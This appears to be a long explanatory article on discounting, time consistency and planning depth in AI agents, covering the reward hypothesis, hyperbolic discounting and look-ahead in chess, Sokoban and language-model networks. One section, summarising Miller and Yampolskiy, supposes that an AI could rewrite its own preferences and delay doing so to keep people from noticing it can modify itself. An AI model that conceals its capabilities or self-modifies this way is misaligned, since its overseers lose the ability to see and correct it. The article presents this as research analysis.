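- **Irrelevance of unrealisable actions:** two policies that lead to the same course of events are equally good.
- **Dynamic consistency:** the agent ranks its plans for what follows an action the same way before and after taking the action.
- **Horizon continuity:** following a policy for n steps and then switching to another approaches the value of never switching as n grows.

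John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy the first four axioms (the *VNM axioms*), we can describe the agent as maximising the average value of a utility. This utility is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are also the only differences between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

Now consider an agent about to take action a in state s. It has one utility for its later plans as seen from before the action, and another as seen from after it. Dynamic consistency says that both rank the plans, and all gambles between them, in the same way. They can therefore differ only in zero point and unit, which gives

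U(before) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × U(after)

where U(after) is an average over the states that might follow. The shift in zero point, R, is the reward for the action, and the change of unit, Γ, is the discount factor. Nothing in the argument makes Γ the same for every state and action. The cliff preferences satisfy all seven axioms, with a discount of 0.5 for a step along the high path and 0.875 for a step along the middle one.

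If γ is the chance of survival, it makes sense for the discount to vary, because some actions are more dangerous than others. Less intuitively, Γ can exceed 1 in places, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. Pitis changes the cliff so that an agent on the high path slips to the middle half the time, and sets Γ to 1.2 for that step. Trying to stay on the high path still has a finite utility, 182.5, because the agent is certain to slip eventually.

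Pitis also proves that for any γ below 1, there is a set of rewards that ranks the agent's best policy first and gives it the right value. With those rewards, a constant γ does no harm to an agent that finds the best policy. But it may rank the other policies wrongly, as in the cliff example, and real agents often have to settle for one of those. Constructing the rewards also requires knowing the value of the best policy in advance.

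### When rewards can express a goal

The reward hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) ask what conditions a goal must meet for this to be true if the reward for each step may depend only on that step.

They start from preferences over histories, the sequences of what an agent observes and does. Their answer is that such a reward exists exactly when the preferences satisfy the VNM axioms and a fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom says that the difference in value between them must shrink by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t:

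u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

When γ(t) is 1, the agent must be indifferent between two gambles on a fair coin. One gives "t, then A" on heads and B on tails, and the other gives "t, then B" on heads and A on tails. This holds even if A is far better than B, because the step t is equally likely in both gambles.

As in Pitis's result, the discount can vary from step to step. A constant γ needs a stricter axiom, which *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls fixed discount indifference.

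The theorem doesn't show that all goals have this form. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that if someone uses a reward of this kind, the goal must satisfy all five axioms, which excludes goals with outcomes that the agent can't compare. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, add that the theorem depends on how one defines a preference between policies. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as better if its results are preferable from some time onward, however late, but other definitions are possible.

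### Testing the consistency axiom

Pitis's proof relies mainly on dynamic consistency, which is closely related to temporal γ-indifference, the fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues. They show that if γ(t) may exceed 1, this axiom can be replaced by a simpler one, which says that putting the same step in front of two futures never changes which is better. Dynamic consistency and the simpler axiom both require that what has already happened not change the ranking of possible futures.

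The best argument for this requirement is an example in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) of what happens without it. An agent chooses each day between work and play. Play brings a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, work brings a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and the agent adds the two returns together.

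| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day the same table applies, so it plays again. It therefore plays forever, the worst of the four plans, even though each part of its goal is consistent on its own.

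Pitis proves that no fixed way of combining objectives with different discount factors can always satisfy both the von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) axioms and dynamic consistency, if the combined agent must also be indifferent between options that score equally on every objective. A household robot that serves two people, one more patient than the other, would face this problem.

The agent can avoid putting off work forever by remembering its past. After one day of play, it multiplies the weight of play by 0.5 and the weight of work by 0.9. On the second day, working forever is worth 2.70 and playing one more day before working is worth 2.68, so it goes to work as planned. The reward for play now depends on how long the agent has been running, so a reward based only on the latest step can't represent it.

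Including memory in an agent's state also allows some goals that would otherwise break Bowling's fifth axiom to satisfy it. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it cares enough about having a steady total, it should choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1. The axiom fails because the past changes which future is better, but it holds again if the earlier reward counts as part of the present state. However, if the state may include the whole history, the axiom rules out much less, and Pitis notes that there may be infinitely many states to handle.

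A more serious objection to the axiom is that consistency lets an agent's initial preferences determine all its later choices. Pitis raises this objection in the 2023 paper, arguing that preferences change and that people today shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences. The axiom is therefore convincing for an agent with one settled goal, but much less so for an agent that serves people who may change their minds.

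### Tasks longer than the horizon

Hutter raises a different objection to a constant γ: for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. A horizon of five steps is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Raising γ lengthens the horizon but doesn't remove the problem. Even with γ = 0.999, an agent offered 1 now or 1,000 after 7,000 steps will take the 1, because it discounts the later reward to 0.91.

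Discounting can also hurt learning. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. For any discount factor γ below 1, the best discounted policy may settle permanently on the worse machine, because the agent gives too little weight to the distant benefits of finding the better one.

Whether this is a defect depends on why the agent discounts. If γ reflects real impatience or a real risk of termination, an agent that takes the 1 chooses correctly by its own standard. Hutter's objection applies when the designer chose γ for convenience and wants the agent to get the 1,000.

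Even then, a designer who knows the task can choose a γ to suit it. Samiei and colleagues found that the best effective horizon was 16 to 32 steps for collecting scattered items, 32 to 512 for reaching a distant goal, and 128 for a task that combined a large, time-limited prize with small nearby rewards. The experiments used small grid worlds with five runs each, but they show that a longer horizon isn't always better in practice and that designers can find a suitable one by trial.

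This reply is weaker for a general-purpose agent, whose designer doesn't know what tasks it will face. Samiei and colleagues tried to automate the choice of discount factor with an agent that learned values for several at once and adjusted how much it relied on each. Over the three tasks in sequence, it collected between 36 and 40 of the 40 points available. In the last task, though, about half of the runs favoured discount factors that did worse when used alone. The method also chooses from a fixed list, so Hutter's objection still applies to the largest γ below 1 on the list. Including γ = 1 removes that limit, but also the guarantee that an endless task has a finite return.

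## Which discount functions let an agent keep to its plan

Hutter objects that any constant γ makes an agent too short-sighted for some tasks. One answer is to let the weights shrink by a smaller fraction at each step. If a reward n steps away has the weight 8/(8 + n), a reward of 1,000 after 7,000 steps is worth 1.14 today, so the agent prefers it to a reward of 1 now.

This is an example of *hyperbolic discounting*, which gives a reward n steps away the weight 1/(1 + κn). The number κ (kappa), here 1/8, sets how steeply the weights fall. A hyperbolic agent may make a plan today and abandon it tomorrow, even if everything happens as it expected.

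An agent is *time-consistent* if it continues to want to carry out its earlier plan. Such an agent can still respond to news, because its plan can include an action for each situation that might arise.

### A preference that reverses

Lattimore and Hutter report that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but change their minds 30 days later, when the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. The agent with weights 8/(8 + n) does the same if each step is a day.

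| Days until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21.1 | 22.6 | $110 |
| 10 | 44.4 | 46.3 | $110 |
| 2 | 80.0 | 80.0 | none |
| 0 | 100.0 | 97.8 | $100 |

When the payments are a month away, waiting the extra day reduces a reward's value by only 1/39, so an extra $10 more than makes up for it. When the $100 is available immediately, waiting the extra day reduces the value by 1/9, and an extra $10 is not enough.

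With a constant daily discount factor γ, each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. An agent choosing between $100 on one day and $110 the next always prefers the $110 if γ is above about 0.91 and the $100 if γ is lower, however far away the two days are.

### The test for a discount function

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) explains these reversals by distinguishing two reasons for giving a future pleasure a particular weight. Someone may value champagne on 26 September more because it is their birthday, or less because the date is far away. As the date approaches, only the weight based on distance changes. Strotz proved that if weights depend on distance, an agent is sure to keep to its plans only if it discounts at a constant rate.

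Lattimore and Hutter extended this result to agents whose discount function changes with age. Let dₖ(t) be the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at date t. The agent is time consistent exactly when, for every age k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

dₖ(t) = αₖ × d₁(t) for every date t from k onwards

In other words, the older agent's weights must be a rescaled copy of its original weights.

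The simple half of the proof is that multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every plan's value by that number, so the best plan stays the best.

For the other half, suppose the agent must choose between rewards at two dates, sized so that the young agent is indifferent between them. If the older agent's weights for the two dates are in a different ratio, it strictly prefers one of the rewards. A small enough increase in the other reward makes the young agent prefer that one without changing the older agent's preference, so the two disagree. A time-consistent agent must therefore keep the same ratio between the weights for every pair of dates, so all its weights change by the same factor.

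Strotz's result follows from the theorem. Suppose the weight w(n) depends only on the delay n. A reward n + 1 steps away today will be n steps away tomorrow, so its weight will change from w(n + 1) to w(n). The theorem requires this change to be by the same factor for every n, so the ratio w(n + 1)/w(n) is a constant, γ.

A fixed lifetime also passes the test. If rewards count fully until a set date and not at all afterwards, their weights never change as the agent ages, so αₖ is always 1. A receding horizon of H steps fails the test because the reward just beyond the horizon has a weight of 0 now and 1 at the next step, and no multiple of 0 equals 1.

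| Discount function | Weight at age k of a reward at date t | Time consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant γ | γᵗ⁻ᵏ | yes |
| Fixed lifetime ending at date m | 1 before m, then 0 | yes |
| Receding horizon of H steps | 1 if t − k is less than H, otherwise 0 | no |
| Hyperbolic, measured from the present | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | no |
| Hyperbolic, measured from the start | 1/(1 + κt) | yes |
| Power | 1/tᵝ, with β above 1 | yes |

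The last two rows show that an agent can become more patient with age and still keep to its plans. Under power discounting with β = 2, an agent gives a reward ten steps away 1/121 of the weight of an immediate one at age 1, and 83% at age 100. The young agent already weighs dates 100 and 110 in that second ratio, so the older agent has no reason to change the plan. This partly answers Hutter's objection, because the effective horizon grows without limit.

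An agent that discounts from a fixed starting point has to know how much time has passed, since the same situation can call for different actions at different times. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) used 50 Atari video games to compare an agent whose hyperbolic discounting ran from the start of the game with one that restarted its discounting at every step. The first agent, which is time-consistent, did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. It also did considerably better than an inconsistent agent that could see the time too, so knowing the time doesn't by itself explain the difference. Each result averages only three training runs.

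### The agent that never collects

Lattimore and Hutter show with an example how badly a receding horizon can work out. An agent can collect a prize once, and waiting brings no reward. The prize is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on, so after t steps of waiting it is worth (t + 1)/(t + 2).

Suppose the agent counts only rewards at the present step and the next one. At the first step, it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. At the second step, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It always intends to collect at the next step but never collects anything.

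To an agent with a constant γ, the plan to wait t steps is worth

γᵗ × (t + 1)/(t + 2)

With γ = 0.9, this gives 0.500 for collecting at once, 0.600 after one step, 0.608 after two and 0.583 after three. The agent plans to wait two steps. When the time comes, it compares 0.75 now with 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for waiting once more, and collects as planned. An agent with a fixed lifetime of ten steps would collect 10/11 at its last step. (An agent with no end point and no discounting could wait forever without ever changing its mind, since for it waiting really is always better.)

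Game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth resemble the agent that never collects, but Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble, presumably because most strategic games don't reward delay in this way. They also prove that small inconsistencies do little damage. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the loss from changing plans, measured by the agent's original weights, is at most a sum of the differences between its weights at different ages. By this bound, an agent with γ = 0.9 that ignores everything more than 100 steps away loses less than 0.001 out of a possible return of about 10. The bound doesn't guarantee a small loss for the two-step agent, because at every step the weight of another reward jumps from 0 to 1.

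In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues looked for inconsistency in simulations using AIXIjs, a program that runs idealised agents in small artificial worlds. Their agent knew exactly how its world worked. At each step it could take a reward of 4 or move along a path that gave 1,000 on the sixth step. Over 200 steps, always taking the 4 gave a total of 792, and always following the path gave 33,000.

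No agent with a constant γ broke the plan it had made one step earlier. Those with γ of 0.4 or less kept taking the 4, and those with γ of 0.6 or more followed the path. Lamont and colleagues also tried eleven values of κ for a hyperbolic agent. At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at each of the 200 steps to take the 4 once more and then set off along the path, so it never set off. At the other ten values it kept to its plans. This is consistent with the theorem, because an inconsistent discount function has to cause a reversal only in some environments.

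A power-discounting agent took the reward of 4 for about 100 steps, then mixed the two options, and finally followed the path every time. It earned 15,412 in reward without any detected change of plan.

These simulations illustrate the behaviour better than they confirm the theory, because their results don't fit the paper's formulas. With κ = 1.8, setting off at once is worth about 100 and setting off one step later about 89, so an exact planner wouldn't delay. A larger κ should also make an agent less patient, but the agents with κ above 1.8 were the ones that followed the path. The power discounter should also have followed the path from the beginning.

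### Agents that foresee their change of mind

The procrastinating agents are naive, because they assume their later selves will carry out the plan. Strotz describes two strategies for someone who foresees that their later self may not. *Precommitment* means removing options from the later self or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz's paper opens with Odysseus asking his crew to tie him up and tighten the ropes if he begs for release. *Consistent planning* means choosing the best plan among those the later self will actually follow.

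Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the difference matters. An agent can take a reward of 4 now, which ends the game, or take 1 now and choose again. At the second step, it can take 3, or take 1 and then 3 at the third step. At first, the agent weights the three steps 2, 1 and 2. By the second step, it weights the remaining two 3 and 1.

| Rewards | Value at the first step | Value at the second step |
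|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | – |
| 1, then 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, then 1, then 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent takes the 1 because it wants the plan worth 9. At the second step it switches to the immediate 3 and ends up with only 5 by its original standard. An agent that foresees the switch takes the 4 at the start and gets 8. If it could commit its later self to the first plan, it would get 9, so it should be willing to give up as much as 1 to be able to do that.

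*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that "an agent with hyperbolic discounting" is therefore an incomplete description. Anyone inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour also has to know how the agent deals with its later selves. For example, someone who buys a gym membership and never exercises may still have wanted to exercise when they bought it.

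Strotz finds precommitment in everyday life, such as in savings plans that people join despite poor returns. He thinks it isn't more common because the future is uncertain, and people will also pay to keep their options open. An artificial agent faces the same difficulty, since blocking a choice it expects to regret may also block the right response to something it didn't foresee.

Consistent planning treats the decision as a game in which each time step has a different player. A policy is an *equilibrium* if no player can do better by changing only its own action. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium always exists under their assumptions, but there may be several. With the growing prize, the two-step agent should wait if its next self will collect, and collect if its next self will wait. One equilibrium therefore collects at odd-numbered steps, earning 1/2 immediately, and another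 collects at even-numbered steps, earning 2/3 one step later. The first player can choose the second equilibrium by waiting, but only if the next player also expects that equilibrium.

A further problem is that if the policy must depend only on the agent's situation, the only equilibrium may be random. Suppose an agent counts only the rewards from the current step and the next. It gets 0.4 for each step it waits and 1 when it stops, which ends the game. Its situation is the same at every step. If its policy is to always stop, the agent at any step could do better by waiting once, for a total of 1.4. If its policy is to always wait, the agent at each step expects 0.8 and would rather stop. In the only equilibrium of this kind, the agent stops with a probability of 1/3 at each step, which makes both actions worth exactly 1.

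In *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, Cao and Wang (2026) prove that random equilibria exist in a wide class of problems with infinitely many situations. Finding them is harder. A standard method repeatedly improves a policy against its own future behaviour. For a version of the problem that adds a small bonus for randomness, they show that this method works if the agent discounts heavily enough. They also found a case with weak discounting in which the method ends up alternating between two policies, although there is only one equilibrium.

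### A general AI that disagrees with its later self

In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) argue that researchers shouldn't assume a highly capable general AI would be time consistent. Economists usually call an agent rational if it can rank all its options without contradiction and picks the best. An agent can meet this definition on Monday and again on Tuesday even if its two rankings differ. Miller and Yampolskiy think that an AI whose preferences emerge unpredictably would almost certainly be time inconsistent, since most discount functions are. An AI that copies human preferences might also copy the way they reverse over time.

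An AI agent whose discounting would make it abandon its plans has a reason to change its own preferences. For example, suppose an agent weights a reward n days away by 1/(1 + n) and can have 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 8 and 10, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16. If the agent can rewrite its preferences on Monday, it can replace the weights with 1/(1 + n + m), where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday the two options are still worth 8 and 10, so it waits. The new weights are hyperbolic discounting measured from a fixed start, which passes Lattimore and Hutter's test for time consistency.

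The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AIs would generally want to preserve their goals. A time-inconsistent AI would be an exception, because changing its preferences would help it get what it currently wants. Miller and Yampolskiy list several reasons why it might not change them. Its developers might have blocked such changes, or it might prefer to bind its later self by limiting that self's intelligence or information. It might also postpone the change to keep people from noticing that it can modify itself.

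The argument about an AI's motives is stronger than the prediction that it would be inconsistent. Most possible discount functions are inconsistent, but this is weak evidence about which ones training produces, because developers don't pick them at random and often train agents with a constant γ. How language models discount has to be measured. But if an AI did have inconsistent preferences, its developers couldn't rely on those preferences to stay the same. Miller and Yampolskiy therefore recommend that developers choose time-consistent preferences if they can.

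### Serving two people

An agent can also become inconsistent by combining goals that are each consistent, as Pitis showed with the agent that put off work forever. The same can happen when an agent serves two people.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine two people, Constantine, with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and Patience, with 0.8. Both receive whatever the agent chooses, and the agent maximises the sum of their values. If it can have 10 today or 15 tomorrow, the 10 is worth 10 + 10 = 20 and the 15 is worth 7.5 + 12 = 19.5, so it takes the 10. If both dates are one day further away, the 10 is worth 5 + 8 = 13 and the 15 is worth 3.75 + 9.6 = 13.35, so it plans to wait for the 15. When the next day comes, it takes the 10 instead, even though Constantine has preferred the 10 and Patience the 15 throughout.

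If many people's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight they give a reward n steps away is 1/(n + 1), which is hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1. Jackson and Yariv also asked volunteers in a laboratory to choose for groups of people with different discount factors. About three quarters of the volunteers were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were time consistent.

Pitis proves that no fixed weighting avoids the problem. When Constantine values two options equally, only Patience's preferences can decide between them, so the agent has to discount as she does. Likewise, the agent has to discount as Constantine does when Patience values two options equally. It can't do both with a single discount factor.

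The history-dependent weights that got Pitis's agent to work also help here. After one day Constantine's weight is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8, so the 10 is worth 13 and the 15 is worth 13.35, and the agent waits for the 15 as planned. But Constantine's influence shrinks quickly, to less than 1% of the total weight after ten days.

Millner and Heal (2018) defend this solution in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*. They point out that Jackson and Yariv's general claim, that fair collective choices must be inconsistent, assumes that the group ranks future options the same way on every date. Without that assumption, shrinking weights make the group consistent. Whether this is fair to Constantine depends on how one measures his welfare. If we use his total as he valued it on the first day, his weight hasn't really shrunk, because he gave later days little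 value from the start. But if we use how he values his future on each new day, he has almost no say in decisions that still affect him.

Pitis proposes *historical discounting* as a compromise. At each step, the agent mixes its inherited weights, with a share of η (eta), and fresh ones, with a share of 1 − η. The agent always follows its first day's preferences if η = 1, and only the current day's if η = 0.

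Pitis tried this on the agent that chooses between work and play, whose preferences shift over the first ten days towards playing only once every ten days. With η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by its first-day preferences. With η = 0, it plays for five days before settling into playing once every ten days, which is worth 2.64. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every ten days, which is worth 3.11. That is only 3% less than with η = 1, and the later preferences still take effect. The loss is small because the agent's first-day preferences give little weight to what happens after a few weeks. It would be larger if the agent were more patient on the first day.

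## How far ahead an agent looks when it plans

An agent that keeps to its plan can still have a bad plan if its planning depth was too small when it made it.

### Searching a tree of moves

The most direct way to plan is to go through every sequence of actions up to some depth and take the first action of the best one. In a game such as chess, the sequences form a tree, and the program assumes its opponent will pick the branches that are worst for the program. In the small tree below, each side has two options. The scores are the program's lead in points, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3 and a queen 9.

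| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Lead after the move | Lead after the reply | Lead after the program's best next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | takes a knight | 1 | −2 | 7 |
| A | retreats | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | attacks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | retreats | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A program that searches one move ahead chooses A, which wins a pawn. Searching two moves ahead, it finds that the opponent can answer A by taking a knight, so it chooses B. Searching three moves ahead, it finds that the opponent would lose a queen by taking the knight. The opponent's best answer to A is therefore to retreat, which leaves the program 2 ahead, so the program chooses A again.

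Each extra move a program looks ahead multiplies the work of searching. With 30 legal moves in every position, there are 900 sequences of two moves, 810,000 of four and 729 million of six. Alpha-beta pruning skips branches that can't affect the result. At best, this lets a program search twice as deep with the same amount of work, but the work still grows exponentially with depth.

Searching to any fixed depth can also cause a mistake that the computer scientist Hans Berliner named the *horizon effect* in 1973. Suppose a chess program searches two moves ahead, its own and the reply, and its bishop is trapped. If it makes a quiet move, the opponent takes the bishop and the program is 3 points behind. If it instead pushes a pawn to attack the queen, the opponent has to respond and captures the pawn. The program then calculates that it is only 1 point behind, because the loss of the bishop now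 comes after the last move it searches. It therefore gives up the pawn, and may give up another on the next turn, but eventually loses the bishop as well.

This resembles the way an agent with a receding horizon postpones endlessly, but here a deeper search would fix the problem. Chess programs reduce it by continuing the search past pending captures until the position is quiet.

### Estimating what lies beyond the search

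Counting pieces at the edge of the search is a crude guess about the rest of the game. A program can learn a better one from experience, for example by training a neural network on many finished games to predict the winner from a position. With such a *value estimate* V̂, the score of a plan of depth d is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵈ⁻¹r_{d−1} + γᵈ V̂(s_d)

where s_d is the state in which the search stops. The first terms are rewards the agent has computed, and the last stands for everything after them.

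The shallow planner described earlier took a reward of 1 now instead of 10 after 20 steps because it had no estimate of the rewards beyond its 15-step search. If it had learned that the state at step 15 is worth 10, it would wait. With an accurate estimate, it would need to search only one step ahead. This is backward induction with a learned value in place of a calculated one.

A shallow search can therefore still account for rewards far in the future, so limiting an agent's planning depth doesn't ensure that it ignores them. By contrast, a value estimate learned with a γ of 0.9 gives little weight to distant rewards.

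Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass without search, reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

### Why a shorter plan can be better

Planning less far ahead can improve an agent's decisions as well as save computation. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that when an agent has learned how its world works from limited data, planning with a shorter horizon can give better results even when judged by a long-term goal. They distinguish the discount factor that defines the goal, γ_goal, from the γ the agent uses when it plans.

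The reason is a form of *overfitting*, in which a learner mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns. Suppose a world has 10 states and 2 actions, so there are 1,024 policies, and the agent knows the rewards but not where its actions lead. If it plans with γ = 0, then, barring ties, only the policy that takes the larger immediate reward in every state can come out best. The agent ignores where its actions lead, so errors about that can't affect its choice.

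As γ rises, the set of policies that could be best in some possible world grows. Every policy already in the set stays, because a policy that is best at a low γ is also best at a higher γ in a slowed-down version of the same world, where each action sometimes leaves the agent where it was. For γ close enough to 1, the set includes at least 256 of the 1,024 policies, provided the best available reward isn't the same in every state. An agent with little data then chooses from a large set using noisy estimates, and may pick a policy that looks good only by chance.

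Jiang and colleagues proved a limit on the loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − p,

loss ≤ (γ_goal − γ) / ((1 − γ_goal)(1 − γ)) + 2/(1 − γ)² × √( ln(2SAN/p) / 2n )

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could be best at γ, and n is how many times the agent has tried each action in each state. The first term is the loss from planning with γ instead of γ_goal, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_goal. The second is the loss from an inaccurate model. It grows with γ and shrinks with more data, so the best γ usually lies between 0 and γ_goal and rises as data accumulates.

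The formula accounts for the direction of the effect but not its size. For example, with γ_goal = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first term alone is 90, even though no return can exceed 100.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with 10 states and 2 actions, and gave the agent 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of experience in each, with 1,000 repetitions. The goal had a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, for an effective horizon of 100 steps. The γ that worked best for planning averaged less than 0.65, an effective horizon of under three steps. It rose with the amount of data.

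Short plans probably do well in these worlds because each action led at random to one of five states, so the effects of a choice soon faded. Where an agent might take a small nearby reward and miss a large one further on, planning with such a low γ could reduce its total reward much more.

A second test suggests that the effect isn't limited to such worlds. A simulated rover had to find out which rocks were worth collecting, in episodes that usually lasted hundreds of steps. Its program had an exact model of the rules but could examine only a sample of possible futures. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 sampled futures, the rover did best at an intermediate planning depth, below the maximum of about 20 steps. The best depth rose with the sample size.

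Recent systems that learn a model of their world show the same pattern. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the planning depth of a trained agent on four simulated control tasks. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, results on three of the tasks were 9% to 86% worse than at the agent's usual depth of 6, because its prediction errors built up. The agent replans from a real observation at every step, so it never needs accurate predictions 20 steps ahead.

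### Look-ahead inside trained networks

Engineers wrote the search in these programs and can read off its depth. A trained network has no depth setting, but it might have learned to compute future steps internally. Researchers often test for this with a *probe*, a simple program they use to try to read a quantity such as a future move from the network's internal activity.

A successful probe shows that a network contains information about the future, but not that the network uses it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that such information may simply be useful for predicting the present. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene by changing the network's internal activity and checking whether its output changes as expected.

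Jenner and colleagues did this with Leela's network. They chose 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version didn't, and made a slightly altered copy of each position. Then, while the network was processing the original position, they replaced its internal activity for one square with the activity from the altered copy.

Leela's choice of move depended unexpectedly on the square where its piece would land on its *next* turn, after the opponent's reply. Altering that square at one middle layer reduced the network's preference for the correct move by enough, on average, to turn a 50% probability into 13%. Altering the most sensitive of the 61 squares with no special role would have reduced it to about 37%. About 1.5 million numbers control the flow of information between squares, and in over a tenth of the puzzles, setting just one of them to zero turned 50% into 18% or less. That number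 controlled the flow of information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one.

Look-ahead was especially likely in these puzzles, so the result doesn't show that Leela looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences for certain kinds of move can override look-ahead in the choice of move.

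Networks that play Sokoban look much further ahead. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to find plans inside a network that nobody had programmed to plan, and changed its behaviour by altering those plans. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan that predicted a network's actions about 50 steps in advance and influenced them.

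The Sokoban network also sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues found that circling gives the network time to compute, and that training rewards this behavior. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that a network of this type solves 4.7% more levels if it gets extra time to process the first position.

The evidence for language models is more mixed. They produce text one token at a time, so a model writing the second line of a rhyming couplet might choose the rhyme first and build the line around it, or might look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end. Hanna and Ameisen (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026) say a model is planning only if its internal representation of a later word both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it. They credit earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku with showing both, because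 changing the model's representation of a planned rhyme, such as "rabbit", changed the end of the line and the words before it.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models continued sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. The largest model got over 80% of the "an" cases right, while the smallest two always wrote "a". Deleting the internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold made it more likely.

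This is planning one word ahead. In couplets, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models end the second line with the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. But the rest of that line led up to the new word no better than the original line did, so Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models seldom plan far ahead.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows how misleading probes can be. In the larger models of three families, Ma and Rui could use probes to read information about the coming rhyme at the line break. They then replaced the internal activity there with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but it had almost no effect in any other model, including one with 70 billion parameters, because those models kept attending to the last word of the first line.

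By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that all 23 models it tested adjusted "a" or "an" to fit the upcoming answer. The results may differ because the experimenters pushed the models towards a particular answer. This shows that a model can prepare for a word, but not that it normally does. Hanna and Ameisen likewise got their mid-sized models to write "an" by amplifying features that were otherwise too weak to produce it.

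None of this limits how far ahead a language model can plan, since it can also write out a plan and then read it. But written plans have difficulties too. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) asked models to predict their next actions in a task, and every model was less accurate when predicting three actions instead of one.

### What long goals require an agent to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proves that if an agent is good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out from its choices how its world behaves. The agent must therefore have learned a *world model*, meaning the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

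The method offers the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a button opens a door with a probability P that the observer doesn't know. The agent can press a red switch and then try to open the door *at most* r times in 10 attempts, or press a blue switch and try to open it *more than* r times. The first switch it presses shows which result it treats as more likely.

If P is 0.7, the chance of more than 6 successes is 65%, so an ideal agent presses blue when r is 6. The chance of at most 7 is 62%, so it switches to red when r is 7. The observer can tell from this switch that P is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, the switch would come when r is 70 and would narrow the range to 0.694 to 0.704.

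Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate f. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − f times the best possible chance. If the agent meets this standard for goals with up to n successive sub-goals, the observer's estimate of P is wrong by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)) )

The table gives this limit for P = 0.5.

| Sub-goals, n | f = 0.1 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.9 |
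|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
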